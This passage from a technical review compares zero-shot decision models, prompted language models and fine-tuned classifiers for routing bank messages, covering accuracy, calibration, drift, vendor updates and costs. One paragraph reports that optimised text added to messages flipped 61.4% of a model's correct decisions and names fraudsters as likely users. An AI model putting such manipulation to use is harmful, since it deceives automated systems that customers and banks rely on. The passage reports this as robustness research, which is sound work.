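Iqbal and colleagues gave Jev about 20 intents per CLINC150 message, always including the right one. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, offered all 150. They sent the same requests to Jev, seven open typed decision models and four open language models, and they fine-tuned DeBERTa on each task's labels. Gemma-4-31B, from Google, was the most accurate of the language models on the workflow decisions and on CLINC150. The table gives accuracy:

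| Task | Options | Jev, no labels | Gemma, no labels | DeBERTa, trained on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow decisions | 2 to 5 | 73.2% | 74.1% | 79.3% |
| CLINC150 intents | 150 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 95.3% |
| Banking77 intents | 77 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 95.0% |
| Emotion, labels agreed by raters | 6 | 60.4% | 57.3% | 75.6% |
| Emotion, labels from hashtags | 6 | 50.4% | 47.4% | 93.8% |
| Politeness of a request | 3 | 65.7% | 66.1% | 72.9% |
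| Whether a talk page will turn hostile | 2 | 55.8% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
| Whether a speaker holds power | 2 | 60.8% | 61.4% | 58.6% |

DeBERTa leads on seven of the eight tasks. No system got more than 64% right on the last two tasks, with or without labels. Another language model produced the workflow labels, so that row measures agreement with that model rather than with people. Banking77 is the closest public stand-in for the bank's router, and a trained classifier scores 13 points higher on it than the best-known typed decision model.

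On CLINC150, Jev and DeBERTa nearly tied on short lists of intents, but DeBERTa led by four points on the full list. Rafe and Das tested different list lengths on the same 600 messages. Jev got 99.0% right with 5 options, 97.5% with 20, 95.7% with 50 and 91.3% with 150. Gemma's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 94.2%. Jev did worse, at 67.3%, when it first chose one of ten domains and then one of that domain's 15 intents, because it chose the wrong domain for 30% of messages.

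Some open models cannot take a long list of options. The English version of Laya, a small typed decision model, dropped from 85.2% accuracy with 20 options to 2.0% with 50, because the descriptions no longer fitted into the space its software reserves for options and the software cut each option down to its bare identifier. Kev-9B kept 85.0% accuracy with 150 options, but its confidence became nearly meaningless. Its developers had used questions with few options to fit a fixed adjustment to its confidence, and with 150 options that adjustment raised its ECE from 0.051 to 0.377.

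### Coverage at a guaranteed error rate

Suppose the bank accepts errors on 5% of the messages that its router decides. For CLINC150's ordinary requests, Rafe and Das set Jev's threshold using labelled messages that they left out of the scoring. Jev then decided 93% of the requests and got 4.9% of those wrong. On the workflow decisions, the same procedure let Jev decide 17% of cases, and it got 5.8% of those wrong, which misses the target. Jev may have missed the target on CLINC150 too, because the sample was small enough that the true error rate could have been as high as 6.6%.

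A procedure called Learn-then-Test replaces the target error rate with a statistical guarantee. The researchers fix 50 candidate thresholds before looking at any data. They test each one on labelled decisions and use the lowest threshold for which they can rule out an error rate above 5% among the decisions above it. To keep the chance of being wrong over all 50 tests to at most 10%, they allow each test only a 0.2% chance. Even a threshold with no errors above it therefore needs at least 122 labelled decisions above it, because 0.95 to the power of 122 is just under 0.002.

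With this guarantee, Jev's coverage fell to 53% on CLINC150, where its actual error rate was 0.9%, and to 8% on the workflow decisions. No system covered more than 16.3% of the workflow decisions. The bank would need people to read almost half of the messages to get the guarantee, although more labelled data would make the test less conservative.

For a language model, the result also depends on how its confidence is measured. Rafe and Das compared two methods with Gemma: asking it to write a probability for each option, and taking the probabilities it assigned to the option names as possible next words. Accuracy was nearly the same with both. On CLINC150, the written probabilities gave 51% guaranteed coverage, but the next-word probabilities gave none because almost all of them were close to 1, so no threshold could separate the decisions.

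### Requests that fit none of the options

A confidence threshold tuned on ordinary messages does not control errors on out-of-scope ones. At the threshold that kept Jev's errors on ordinary messages near 5%, it assigned an intent to 31% of out-of-scope messages. If one message in ten is out of scope, then out of 1,000 messages Jev would decide about 828 ordinary ones, with 39 errors, and wrongly assign an intent to 31 out-of-scope ones. Its error rate on the messages it decided would be 8%. Kev-9B assigned an intent to only 1.5% of out-of-scope messages, but it decided 61% of the ordinary ones, against 92% for Jev.

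An explicit "out of scope" option helps some models. Jev chose it for 58.5% of out-of-scope messages and only 0.3% of ordinary ones. The option and a new threshold together cut the share of out-of-scope messages that Jev let through to 19.5%, at about the same coverage. Qwen3.6-27B, another language model, let through 3.5% this way, but four of the open typed decision models hardly ever chose the option.

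DeBERTa's confidence was the best at separating ordinary requests from out-of-scope ones. It was higher for a random ordinary request than for a random out-of-scope one 98.9% of the time, compared with 92.1% for Jev. In Rodrigues and Vas's test, RoBERTa had classified many out-of-scope messages as ordinary intents, so a threshold on a trained classifier's confidence may be safer than relying on its out-of-scope class. Iqbal and colleagues saw a similar difference when their word-count classifier picked the wrong group of intents and so left the right intent off the list. Zero-shot systems were still 70 to 84% confident in their answers, while DeBERTa was 42 to 51% confident.

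### Option names, wording and example order

Typed decision models can follow an option's name over its definition. Rafe and Das measured this effect on yes-or-no questions by swapping the names while keeping the definitions fixed, so that "yes" appeared beside the definition of "no". The swap changed 50.5% of Jev's answers to the workflow questions and 97.2% of its answers to the question of whether a talk page will turn hostile. Repeating an unchanged workflow question changed only 1.3% of answers.

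Four open typed decision models, including Kev-9B and Nimble-9B, changed at most 6.5% of their answers on the workflow questions. The prompted language models changed more, with 17.2% for Gemma and between 40% and 49% for Qwen3.6-27B and Mistral-Small-24B. When the option names were digits or random letters, at most 2.8% of Jev's answers differed from those it gave with the normal names. A bank that can't be sure its option names fit their definitions should therefore use neutral names and put all the meaning into the descriptions.

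Extra text in a message can have the same effect. Tang and Zheng describe an experiment in which the added text did not change the right answer. Neutral additions changed 2.2% of the decisions that Jev had got right at first, additions written to push it towards a wrong option changed 16.9%, and additions optimised by repeated attempts changed 61.4%. Ordinary customers do not optimise their messages to mislead a router, but fraudsters might.

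The format of the reply can also change measured accuracy. On CLINC150, Qwen3.6-27B copied each option's description next to its name in 160 of 600 replies, and the scoring program could not read them. Its accuracy was 68.3% when those replies counted as failures and 90.7% when they were accepted. Iqbal and colleagues found that prompt format can distort comparisons between models. Tev1-4B, an open typed decision model, seemed to gain 10 points on financial news from its decision training, but the gain disappeared when its base model, Qwen3.5-4B, received a plainer prompt.

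Rewording a question changes a model's probabilities as well as its answers. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), researchers asked seven models the same safety question about images in 15 wordings and averaged each model's 15 probabilities. On one benchmark, the average was a better forecast than a constant guess of 40.3% (the share of unsafe examples in the training data) for six of the seven models, but on a second benchmark it was better for only two. Averaging over wordings therefore does not replace checking the probabilities on the company's own data.

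The order of solved examples matters less for classification than for reasoning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) tested the same examples in five random orders. With more examples, accuracy varied less between the orders on classification tasks and more on reasoning tasks. This fits the many-shot test on Banking77, where the order hardly mattered. A bank with a long prompt for sorting messages can probably ignore the order, but one that asks a model to work out a fee in several steps should test it.

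### Repeated requests and updated models

Jev's answer to the same request can vary. Iqbal and colleagues sent 500 test examples from each data set to Jev four times. It repeated its prediction for 96.4 to 99.8% of examples, depending on the data set, but returned exactly the same probabilities for only 19.4 to 87.4%. Hate speech was the least stable on both counts. The probability of an option differed by as much as 0.29 between runs, so a message near the threshold may go through automatically in one run and be sent to a person in another. Four open models that the researchers ran on their own computer gave identical probabilities when they scored 50 examples twice.

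Vendors also change hosted models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 models from ten providers every hour for more than four months, asking each for a single token and its probability. They counted a change only when the difference from earlier answers was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive, even for models with public weights, because each provider decides how to run them.

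*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that such changes can lower accuracy, make the model refuse requests it used to answer, and produce replies that no longer have the format the customer's software needs. The paper recommends treating an update like a new version of any other software component, with automatic tests that block it until it meets set standards. Customers can do this only if the vendor lets them stay on the old version. Rafe and Das requested Jev 1.13.0 by number through TypeSafe's own software kit, because the name for the latest version can start pointing to a new version without notice. Iqbal and colleagues, who reached Jev through another company's service, report that they could not keep the version fixed.

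In Bodner's tests, Jev 1.14 coped worse than 1.13 with wrongly labelled examples, which shows that an update can matter. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) describes a teaching tool called Coteach whose accuracy at classifying maths tasks fell from 75% to 50% between two test dates. Adding solved examples to the prompt restored it to 75%. The test had only 12 tasks, so the fall was only three tasks and could easily be chance.

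When a vendor retires a model, its customers must switch to another by the vendor's deadline. The old threshold is then of little use, because the same 5% target gave 92% coverage with Jev and 61% with Kev-9B on the same messages. The bank needs labelled messages to set a new threshold and recheck the prompt and option names. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds a problem for regulated companies, whose compliance documents may describe a model that the vendor no longer serves. A company that holds its own classifier's weights can avoid these problems by running the same file for years, but the messages it receives will change.

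### Inputs that change over time

*Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) tested sentiment models, without retraining them, on 12,279 social media posts from major events. Accuracy dropped by up to 23.4% on posts about COVID-19 and up to 15.6% on posts about elections. A change of source can be as damaging as a change of date. For example, emotion classifiers trained on one data set performed worse than zero-shot systems on another.

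Training on labels can make a pretrained model less robust. When Radford and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to fit a new last layer to CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNet rose by nine percentage points. Average accuracy on seven other image datasets, which show similar objects in different styles or settings, fell slightly because the new layer had learned patterns specific to ImageNet.

*Drift Happens* (2026) found the same trade-off over time. Researchers trained different kinds of network on data up to a given date and tested them on earlier and later periods, in three fields with long records. The features that raised a network's accuracy within the training period were the first to stop working afterwards. The standard test, which takes its examples from the same period as the training data, therefore favours the networks whose accuracy will fall most on later data.

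Prompted models also become outdated, because their pretraining data ends at some date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) measures this with models pretrained on text from different years. It takes a model's error at predicting text from a given year and subtracts the error of a model pretrained on text from that year, to correct for some years being harder to predict than others. In three collections of text, this excess error was smallest for neighbouring years and grew steadily as the years got further apart. It was larger for text written after the training year than for text written before it, and deployed models are used on later text.

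The excess error is in predicting words, and a small rise in it may not matter for sorting messages. A direct comparison would score a prompted model and a trained classifier every month on the same stream. *Drift Happens* comes closest. It compares frozen pretrained encoders with networks trained end to end, but the encoders still need a classifier trained on labels. A bank could run the direct comparison by labelling a random sample of each month's messages and scoring both systems on it. With 100 labelled messages a month, the bank would notice a collapse like the one on COVID-19 posts but not a slow loss of two or three points a year.

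## What companies report and what practitioners choose

Companies that run these systems on their own customers can measure outcomes that cannot be measured with a public test set, such as whether people buy more. Their reports vary greatly in strength. In a randomized live test, a company randomly assigns users to different systems and compares what the groups do. In an offline test, which is weaker, the systems answer saved cases and nobody acts on the answers. Some companies state a conclusion without publishing figures. Surveys of which methods people use do not measure accuracy.

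### Live tests

No published live test seems to compare a zero-shot classifier with one trained on a company's own labels. Companies keep most of their experiments private, so some have probably run this comparison without publishing it.

The closest published test involves writing code, which is a very different job from sorting messages into 77 intents. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a blind randomized experiment from September 2025 in which Google gave some users ordinary Gemini and others a version fine-tuned for its own software engineering. Users accepted more of the fine-tuned version's code, and more of that code survived. Users of ordinary Gemini complained of a drop in quality, although they did not know which version they had. Ordinary Gemini also needed significantly more turns to get internal build rules and imports right. These rules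 are local conventions, like the terrorism coders' use of "Unknown", and general pretraining is unlikely to cover them.

Online shops publish more live tests, but these usually compare a trained model with the shop's previous system. In *PageLLM* (2025), a language model trained to arrange whole pages of search results replaced a shop's ranking system for half its traffic. The test ran for more than a week and reached over 10 million users. Purchases per user rose by 1.01% and the total value of goods sold by 0.44%.

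Detecting gains this small takes a lot of traffic. The bank would need about 13,500 messages in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that a new router had raised the share of correctly routed messages from 90% to 91%. Someone would also have to check which messages had gone to the right team.

Some live figures come from before-and-after comparisons rather than randomized tests. *IndustryLLM* (2026) reports that the transaction-conversion rate on Alibaba's industrial marketplace rose by 7.11% in relative terms after a trained model began to clean up complex search queries. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the model's effect from that of a season or a sales campaign. Alibaba also ran randomized tests, with about 100,000 users a day in each group.

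### Offline tests with a trained rival

The largest advantage for training in a company's own data comes from Walmart, where a system grades how well a product advert fits a shopper's search on a scale from 0 ("Embarrassing") to 4 ("Excellent"). Rokon, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRelAnnotator*, fine-tuned three models on 1.2 million pairs of searches and products. They tested them on pairs that trained raters had graded:

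| Model | Labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none | 68.2% |
| Claude 3 | none | 70.1% |
| DeBERTa | 1.2 million | 87.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 1.2 million | 88.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.2 million | 88.9% |

The raters agree with each other 89% of the time, so the fine-tuned models have little room left to improve. Most of the 1.2 million labels were not needed to beat the language models. With 50,000 labels, the smallest training set Rokon and colleagues report, DeBERTa already scored 81.3%, 11 points above Claude 3. At their price of $0.50 per label, that set cost $25,000.

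GPT-4 and Claude 3 are several generations old, and a current model would probably narrow the gap. The paper does not describe the prompt, so the language models may not have seen the raters' guidelines, without which a reader would struggle to tell a 3 from a 4. The fine-tuned models lose 10 to 15% of their accuracy if the input differs even slightly from the template used in training. Walmart uses the system only offline, for jobs such as preparing training data and checking search quality, and has processed more than 150 million pairs with it since the third quarter of 2024.

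In the telecom study by Sauter and colleagues (2026), which Weisser and Lukassen summarise, zero-shot GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.95 on recorded calls, against 0.91 for the provider's fine-tuned classifier. That classifier is a stronger baseline than most because the provider was using it in production.

But the test contained only 28 churn cases. If both scores are for the churn class, an F1 of 0.95 means three mistakes and an F1 of 0.91 means five, a difference that could easily be luck. The study is decent evidence that a prompted model can replace a working classifier on this task without an obvious loss, but almost no evidence that it is better. Sauter and colleagues also did not measure calibration, which the provider would need before letting either system act alone.

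Lucca's inbox study is the smallest of these, but it also records what Lucca did with the results. Logistic regression had the highest measured accuracy on every question, including the type of email, its urgency and whether it needed a reply. On each question, though, its lead over at least one hosted zero-shot model was not statistically significant. The regression's main fault was ignoring emails that needed action. Lucca moved the cutoff for ignoring an email, using only the training emails to choose the new value, and the number wrongly ignored fell from 12 to 7, compared with 3 for Gemma.

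A second task in the same inbox was to assign each email to one of the owner's 18 projects. On 352 emails, the logistic regression got 76.1% right. Nimble v4-max, a hosted typed decision model, got 28.1% right when it saw only the project names and 68.2% after Lucca wrote a one-line description of each project.

Descriptions help less when the labels depend on the owner's personal judgement. Two annotators relabelled 60 emails without seeing the existing labels. Their kappa (a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was above 0.8 for the type of email but only 0.15 and 0.05 for whether it needed a reply. The "needed action" label on 68 emails therefore partly reflects one person's habits, and the systems could rank differently on another owner's emails.

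After the measurements, Lucca rewrote the email assistant but did not use the system with the highest measured accuracy. In the new assistant's first six days, a generative language model classified 102 of 129 emails and fixed rules handled the other 27. Lucca also stopped using any model to identify how a sender is related to the owner. Copying the relationship from other emails by the same sender was correct 98.6% of the time when such emails existed. Gemma, which inferred it from the text of each message, was correct 60.2% of the time on all the emails.

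### Contact-centre calls without a trained rival

Dialpad, a company that handles business calls, published the broadest offline test on private data. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification*, compared nine typed decision models with thirteen prompted language models, all without examples. Six of the eight tasks are classification:

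- the outcome of a call, from 30 labels
- the purpose of a call, from another 30
- whether the call met a service standard
- whether the agent carried out a required step, such as checking the caller's identity
- the customer's intent, from 4 to 21 options
- which of three help articles answers the question, if any

Selected results, in percent:

| Model | Kind | Average accuracy, six tasks | Intent requests that fit an option | Intent requests that fit none |
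|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | prompted | 78.6 | 86.4 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | prompted | 77.4 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-Decision-1 | typed | 76.2 | 83.3 | 86.8 |
| OpenJev | typed | 75.9 | 92.2 | 27.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | typed | 75.9 | 89.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | prompted | 75.6 | 87.5 | 56.9 |
| Jev 1.13 | typed | 75.5 | 92.1 | 21.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | prompted | 73.9 | 90.5 | 29.2 |
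| Clef Flash | typed | 70.2 | 86.4 | 6.3 |

The averages are close, but the last column varies widely. All the typed decision models except Gemini-Decision-1 recognised only 6 to 27% of the requests that had no valid intent, and assigned the rest to an intent anyway. Most language models also had this problem, with ten of the thirteen catching fewer than 42% of these requests.

As on CLINC150, the ranking depends on the share of messages that fit no option, which was 19% of the intent requests in Dialpad's test. If the rates in the table stay the same, Jev gets more requests right than Gemini 3.8 Flash when that share is below about 8%, and fewer when it is higher. A confidence threshold does not solve this problem, because 12 of the 14 intent requests that Jev got wrong with at least 90% confidence had no valid intent.

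In the other two tasks, a model judges the output of AI systems, such as call summaries. Laskar and colleagues measured how often these judgments agreed with those of two stronger language models, not with those of people. They also showed each pair of summaries or action lists in both orders. GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose whichever came first both times for 45.6% of the pairs. Jev tended to favor the second, choosing it both times for 24.6%.

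The study did not test a trained classifier, so it cannot show that zero-shot models match supervised learning on these calls. On the call-outcome task, the best model got 55.2% right. Possible reasons include that Dialpad's 30 outcome labels follow conventions a trained classifier would have learned, or that they are too inconsistent for any system to predict. Laskar and colleagues note that nobody documented how the labels were created. Training a classifier on some of the calls and testing it on the rest would have helped to separate these two explanations.

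The intent requests are also synthetic, although the calls are real. Dialpad still has a good practical reason to prefer zero-shot models. Each customer may use a different list of labels, so supervised learning could require a new training set for each one.

### A written policy in place of labels

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which anyone can download and run, take a written policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with reasoning, so users can apply new rules without new labels. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum writes down what counts as cheating and can change the rule later without retraining anything.

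OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results on three tests:

| Model | Several policies at once, accuracy | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
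| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The first test is very strict because each model receives several policies with every text and must give the right verdict under all of them. With seven policies, a model that got 90% of single verdicts right, with its mistakes spread at random, would pass only 48% of texts. On ToxicChat, a set of real queries to a chatbot, the safeguard models score slightly below GPT-5.

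OpenAI used labels to train these models, although they need none for a new policy. It trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts, and gpt-oss-safeguard is the public version of that approach. This training probably explains the lead of 12 to 14 points over the ordinary gpt-oss models on the first test. The approach resembles the two-stage learner from the theory section, where labels from earlier tasks reduce the number needed for a new one.

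OpenAI also states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. It publishes no scores for such a classifier, so the size of the difference is unknown. The statement is somewhat more credible because it is unfavorable to the product OpenAI was announcing. The company recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when a risk is new or changing, when the content is too subtle for a small classifier, when there are too few examples to train on, or when explainable labels matter more than speed.

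OpenAI uses the two approaches together internally. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers pick out the relevant content and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. In some launches, this kind of safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing.

Other companies report only how well their current system works. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a Microsoft tool that answers planners' what-if questions. The deployed version uses GPT-4 and is about 90% accurate, and the research team was still examining smaller open models that might replace GPT-4. This figure can show that the tool is good enough for Microsoft, but not what a fine-tuned model would have scored on the same questions.

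### What builders of AI agents choose

In interviews for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), 14 of 20 teams building AI agents said they used models without fine-tuning, that is, without changing the weights. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. The study's headline figure of 70% comes from these 20 interviews. The study also surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot.

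Two teams said that existing models already met their needs. Teams also reported that fine-tuning takes a lot of work, which they have to repeat whenever they move to a new version of the underlying model. The price of a large hosted model rarely deterred them, because it was negligible compared with the salaries of the doctors or senior engineers whose time the agent saved.

Five teams fine-tuned on labelled examples. Two always did so, because knowledge of the business improved the results. The other three did so only for some large clients, when training data existed and the cost was justified. Four of the five used the fine-tuned model alongside an ordinary one. A sixth team, working on scientific discovery, used a model trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights by rewarding good outcomes.

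Of the four teams with strict limits on response time, three had changed their models' weights, and the fourth kept a commercial model and saved time by other means, such as caching. Only three of the other 16 teams had changed any weights. With so few teams, this difference could be chance, and Pan and colleagues present it only as an observation. But it makes sense, because a small fine-tuned model can answer much faster than a large hosted one, as RoBERTa did in Rodrigues and Vas's test.

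Most agents have no such limit. In the survey, 66% of deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. Many of them prepare work in the background for an employee to check. A bank's message router, by contrast, chooses from a fixed list of answers and makes thousands of similar decisions a day, often with no person checking. The agent teams' reasons for avoiding fine-tuning apply to it only in part. The bank could train a small classifier without depending on any vendor's next model, and the router's decisions would not replace a senior engineer's time.

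### Public projects that call Jev

*Jev in the Wild* (Ling, Xue and Ye, 2026) found 2,170 public GitHub projects using Jev, the first typed decision model, one week after its release. Of these, 1,865 were new and 305 were existing projects that had added Jev. An AI agent selected and labeled the projects, including a project only if its code or documentation showed Jev doing a concrete task. A second copy of the same agent checked the main decisions.

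In 77% of the projects, Jev judges some property of an input, such as whether a message is urgent. It scores or ranks things in 52% and chooses an action in 31%, and many projects do more than one of these. Only 184 projects (8.5%) mainly sort text into categories, which is the bank's problem. Games and simulations are the largest group, with 227 projects.

GitHub users showed the most interest in other uses. Projects that choose between models, tools or steps in a workflow make up 12% of the total but received 41% of the stars, which are a kind of public bookmark. Ling and colleagues point out that stars go to whole projects, so when a famous project adds Jev, the count includes all the stars it had earlier.

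The study measures interest and does not test whether Jev's answers are right. It also covers only the first week, which is hardly enough time for a developer to build something, label several thousand examples and train a competing model. Data on whether people still use these projects months later would be more informative, but would not show how accurate the projects are.

### Why adoption is weak evidence of accuracy

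Much of the difficulty in interpreting these reports comes from selection bias. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network and studied only systems that had reached a pilot or production, so their sample omits teams that tried prompting, got poor results and gave up. A company without labels also cannot choose supervised learning at first, so its choice mostly reflects its lack of labels. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as estimates of how common each practice is.

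Many adopters never compare their system with a trained model. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 39% had compared their agent with an alternative such as existing software or human work, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no fixed set of test cases and relied on methods such as A/B tests and user feedback. These can show whether customers are satisfied, but not whether a trained model would have made fewer mistakes.

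A high score can be uninformative unless it is compared with a baseline. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) examines products that use a language model to predict which of two web page designs will win a live test. The public collections of past tests contain mostly wins for the new design, because companies test designs they believe in and prefer to publish successes. A program that always picks the new design is therefore right about 75 to 85% of the time on these collections, but it can't help a company decide which designs to launch.

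Convenience explains many choices that look like judgements about accuracy. A developer can write a prompt in an afternoon without any labels. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 79% wrote their prompts by hand, with or without help from a language model. Prompting can become less convenient when models are upgraded, because prompts and tests that suit one model can break with the next. Some of the interviewed teams keep old models running next to new ones for this reason. These teams give the difficulty of upgrading as a reason not to fine-tune, but prompting does not remove that difficulty.

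Vendors also have an interest in making the comparison favor their products. TypeSafe's home page advertises a 444-fold cost advantage for its typed decision model. Weisser and Lukassen found a much smaller, though still large, saving on churn messages, where the leading paid typed decision models were 14 to 78 times cheaper than GPT-6.2 Sol, the most accurate language model in their test.

Researchers who train their own models also have an incentive to report good results for them. The papers on PageLLM, IndustryLLM and the Walmart system all describe models that the researchers had trained themselves, and a company is less likely to publish a paper showing that a prompt could have replaced a year of labelling. A more useful report would come from a company that had trained a classifier, tried a current zero-shot model on the same live traffic and had no product of either kind to sell.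 The telecom provider came closest, but it had only 28 churn cases.

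## Cost, speed and systems that combine both

A trained classifier costs most at the start, and a prompted model costs most in use. If the two are equally accurate, the bank can work out how many messages it has to handle before training pays for itself:

break-even calls = (labelling + building + upkeep) ÷ saving per call

The saving per call is the price of one prompted call minus the cost of running the trained model once.

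### A worked break-even

Suppose the bank buys 2,500 labels at $0.20 each and spends $5,000 on engineering, for a total of $5,500. The label count is a mid-range guess, since the crossover budgets Iqbal and colleagues measured ranged from about 100 labels to several thousand. If the trained model costs nothing to run and replaces a prompted one at $0.25 per 1,000 calls, the price of Claude Haiku in Rodrigues and Vas's test, training breaks even after 22 million calls. At $10 per 1,000 calls, it breaks even after 550,000. A bank with 10,000 messages a day would break even after six years in the first case and 55 days in the second.

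Labels make up only 9% of the outlay. Free labels would lower the break-even from 22 million calls to 20 million, and labels at Walmart's price of $0.50 would raise it to 25 million. If the engineering cost $500 instead of $5,000, the break-even would drop to 4 million. Computing adds little to the cost, since Iqbal and colleagues trained all their classifiers on a single consumer graphics card. The labels the bank needs for testing don't belong in the formula, because the bank would have to buy them for the prompted model too.

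Upkeep changes the answer more. Suppose the list of intents changes every year and each update takes 1,000 new labels and $1,800 of engineering, or $2,000 in all, spread evenly over the year:

| Calls a year | Price per 1,000 prompted calls | Break-even, list never changes | Break-even, list changes yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.65 million | $0.25 | 6 years | never |
| 10 million | $0.25 | 2.2 years | 11 years |
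| 22 million | $0.25 | 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 3.65 million | $10 | 55 days | 58 days |

At $0.25 per 1,000 calls, the bank needs 8 million calls a year just to cover the cost of the updates. If the list changed so much that the bank had to spend the full $5,500 again every year, it would need 22 million calls.

These calculations assume equal accuracy. On Banking77, with all 77 intents to choose from, DeBERTa got 95.0% right and Jev 82.1%, so Jev made about 13 more mistakes per 100 messages. If each misrouted message wastes ten cents of a clerk's time, those extra mistakes cost $12.90 per 1,000 messages, about fifty times the price of the Haiku calls. Adding this to the bank's saving per call lowers the break-even to roughly 420,000 messages. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because DeBERTa was trained on the full training set rather than 2,500 labels. Where the prompted model makes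 fewer mistakes, including their cost makes training less worthwhile.

### What the published price gap includes

The most detailed price comparison is in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026). It compares three fine-tuned encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT) with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with and without solved examples. Two data sets cover sentiment and two cover topics. The encoders ran on a small rented server without a graphics card, and the prices date from January 2026.

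| Data set | Best encoder, macro-F1 | Best prompted, macro-F1 | Encoders, $ per million requests | Prompted, $ per million requests | Encoders, median ms | Prompted, median ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 94.8 | 96.5 | 12–33 | 843–2,120 | 235–622 | 345–1,315 |
| SST-2 (short film phrases) | 94.4 | 94.4 | 5–8 | 192–600 | 98–147 | 326–1,394 |
| AG News (4 topics) | 94.6 | 91.4 | 6–10 | 276–1,272 | 108–197 | 332–1,435 |
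| DBpedia (14 topics) | 99.4 | 98.8 | 7–11 | 463–2,702 | 133–206 | 406–1,128 |

Valdes Gonzalez concludes that the encoders are 10 to 100 times cheaper and faster than the prompted models. The price gap fits or exceeds that range, from 25 times on SST-2 to 384 times on DBpedia, but the conclusion overstates the speed gap. The largest gap in median response time is 14 times, GPT-4o was usually only two to four times slower than the encoders, and on the long IMDB reviews it was faster than BERT and RoBERTa. The prompted models compare worse on their slowest requests. On AG News, 1% of few-shot Claude requests took longer than 5.8 seconds, against about half a second for the encoders.

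Including solved examples in the prompt multiplied the price by 1.8 to 4.1. The examples raised macro-F1 by about three points on SST-2 for both models, but lowered Claude's score on both topic datasets.

The study also ranks the models by a single score, which divides macro-F1 by cost and then lowers the result for slow responses. Macro-F1 varies by a few points and cost by a factor of hundreds, so the ranking mostly reflects cost. DistilBERT comes first on every data set, including IMDB, where its macro-F1 is the lowest of the seven set-ups. A program that labelled every IMDB review positive would have a macro-F1 of 33, and if it cost $1 per million requests, it would score higher than all seven.

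Prices have since spread out in both directions. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices, lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 and $5 at its release, according to Willison (2025), and the hosting company Inference offers MiniMax M3.1 Flash, a large open model, at $0.10 and $0.50. The next table applies these prices to a zero-shot AG News request with 122 input tokens and 5 output tokens, which are Claude Sonnet 4.5's counts:

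| Model | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $1,175 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $441 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $147 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | $15 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | $10 |
| Jev, at $0.042 per million input tokens | $5 |

The price gap is still about two orders of magnitude for the strongest models, but it has almost disappeared for the cheapest language models and has reversed for Jev. These estimates are rough because models count tokens differently, and they assume that the model answers without reasoning first. At $40 per million output tokens, 200 tokens of reasoning per request would add $8,000 to the Fable or Astra row. The table compares only prices, and Valdes Gonzalez tested none of the newer models.

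The encoder prices also understate what a small company would pay, because they assume the server is always busy. BERT needs about 0.2 seconds per AG News text, so one server could classify about 439,000 texts a day. A bank with 10,000 messages a day would use it about 2% of the time. Keeping the server on all day at the same rates costs $4.58, while 10,000 Haiku calls at $0.25 per 1,000 cost $2.50. Below roughly 18,000 messages a day, the server costs more to run than the calls it replaces, so training an encoder would never save money. Some cloud services switch off idle servers, but the first message after a pause then has to wait for the server to start, and Valdes Gonzalez left such waits out of the measurements. A word-count model avoids the problem because it can run on a machine the bank already has.

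The prices also exclude labels. AG News has 120,000 training examples, which would cost $24,000 to label at $0.20 each. RoBERTa would have to handle 56 million requests to save that much compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and about five billion compared with MiniMax M3.1 Flash. A company would not buy that many labels, though, because in Pecher and colleagues' tests a small classifier needed only about 300 to outperform the best few-shot model of 2024 on AG News.

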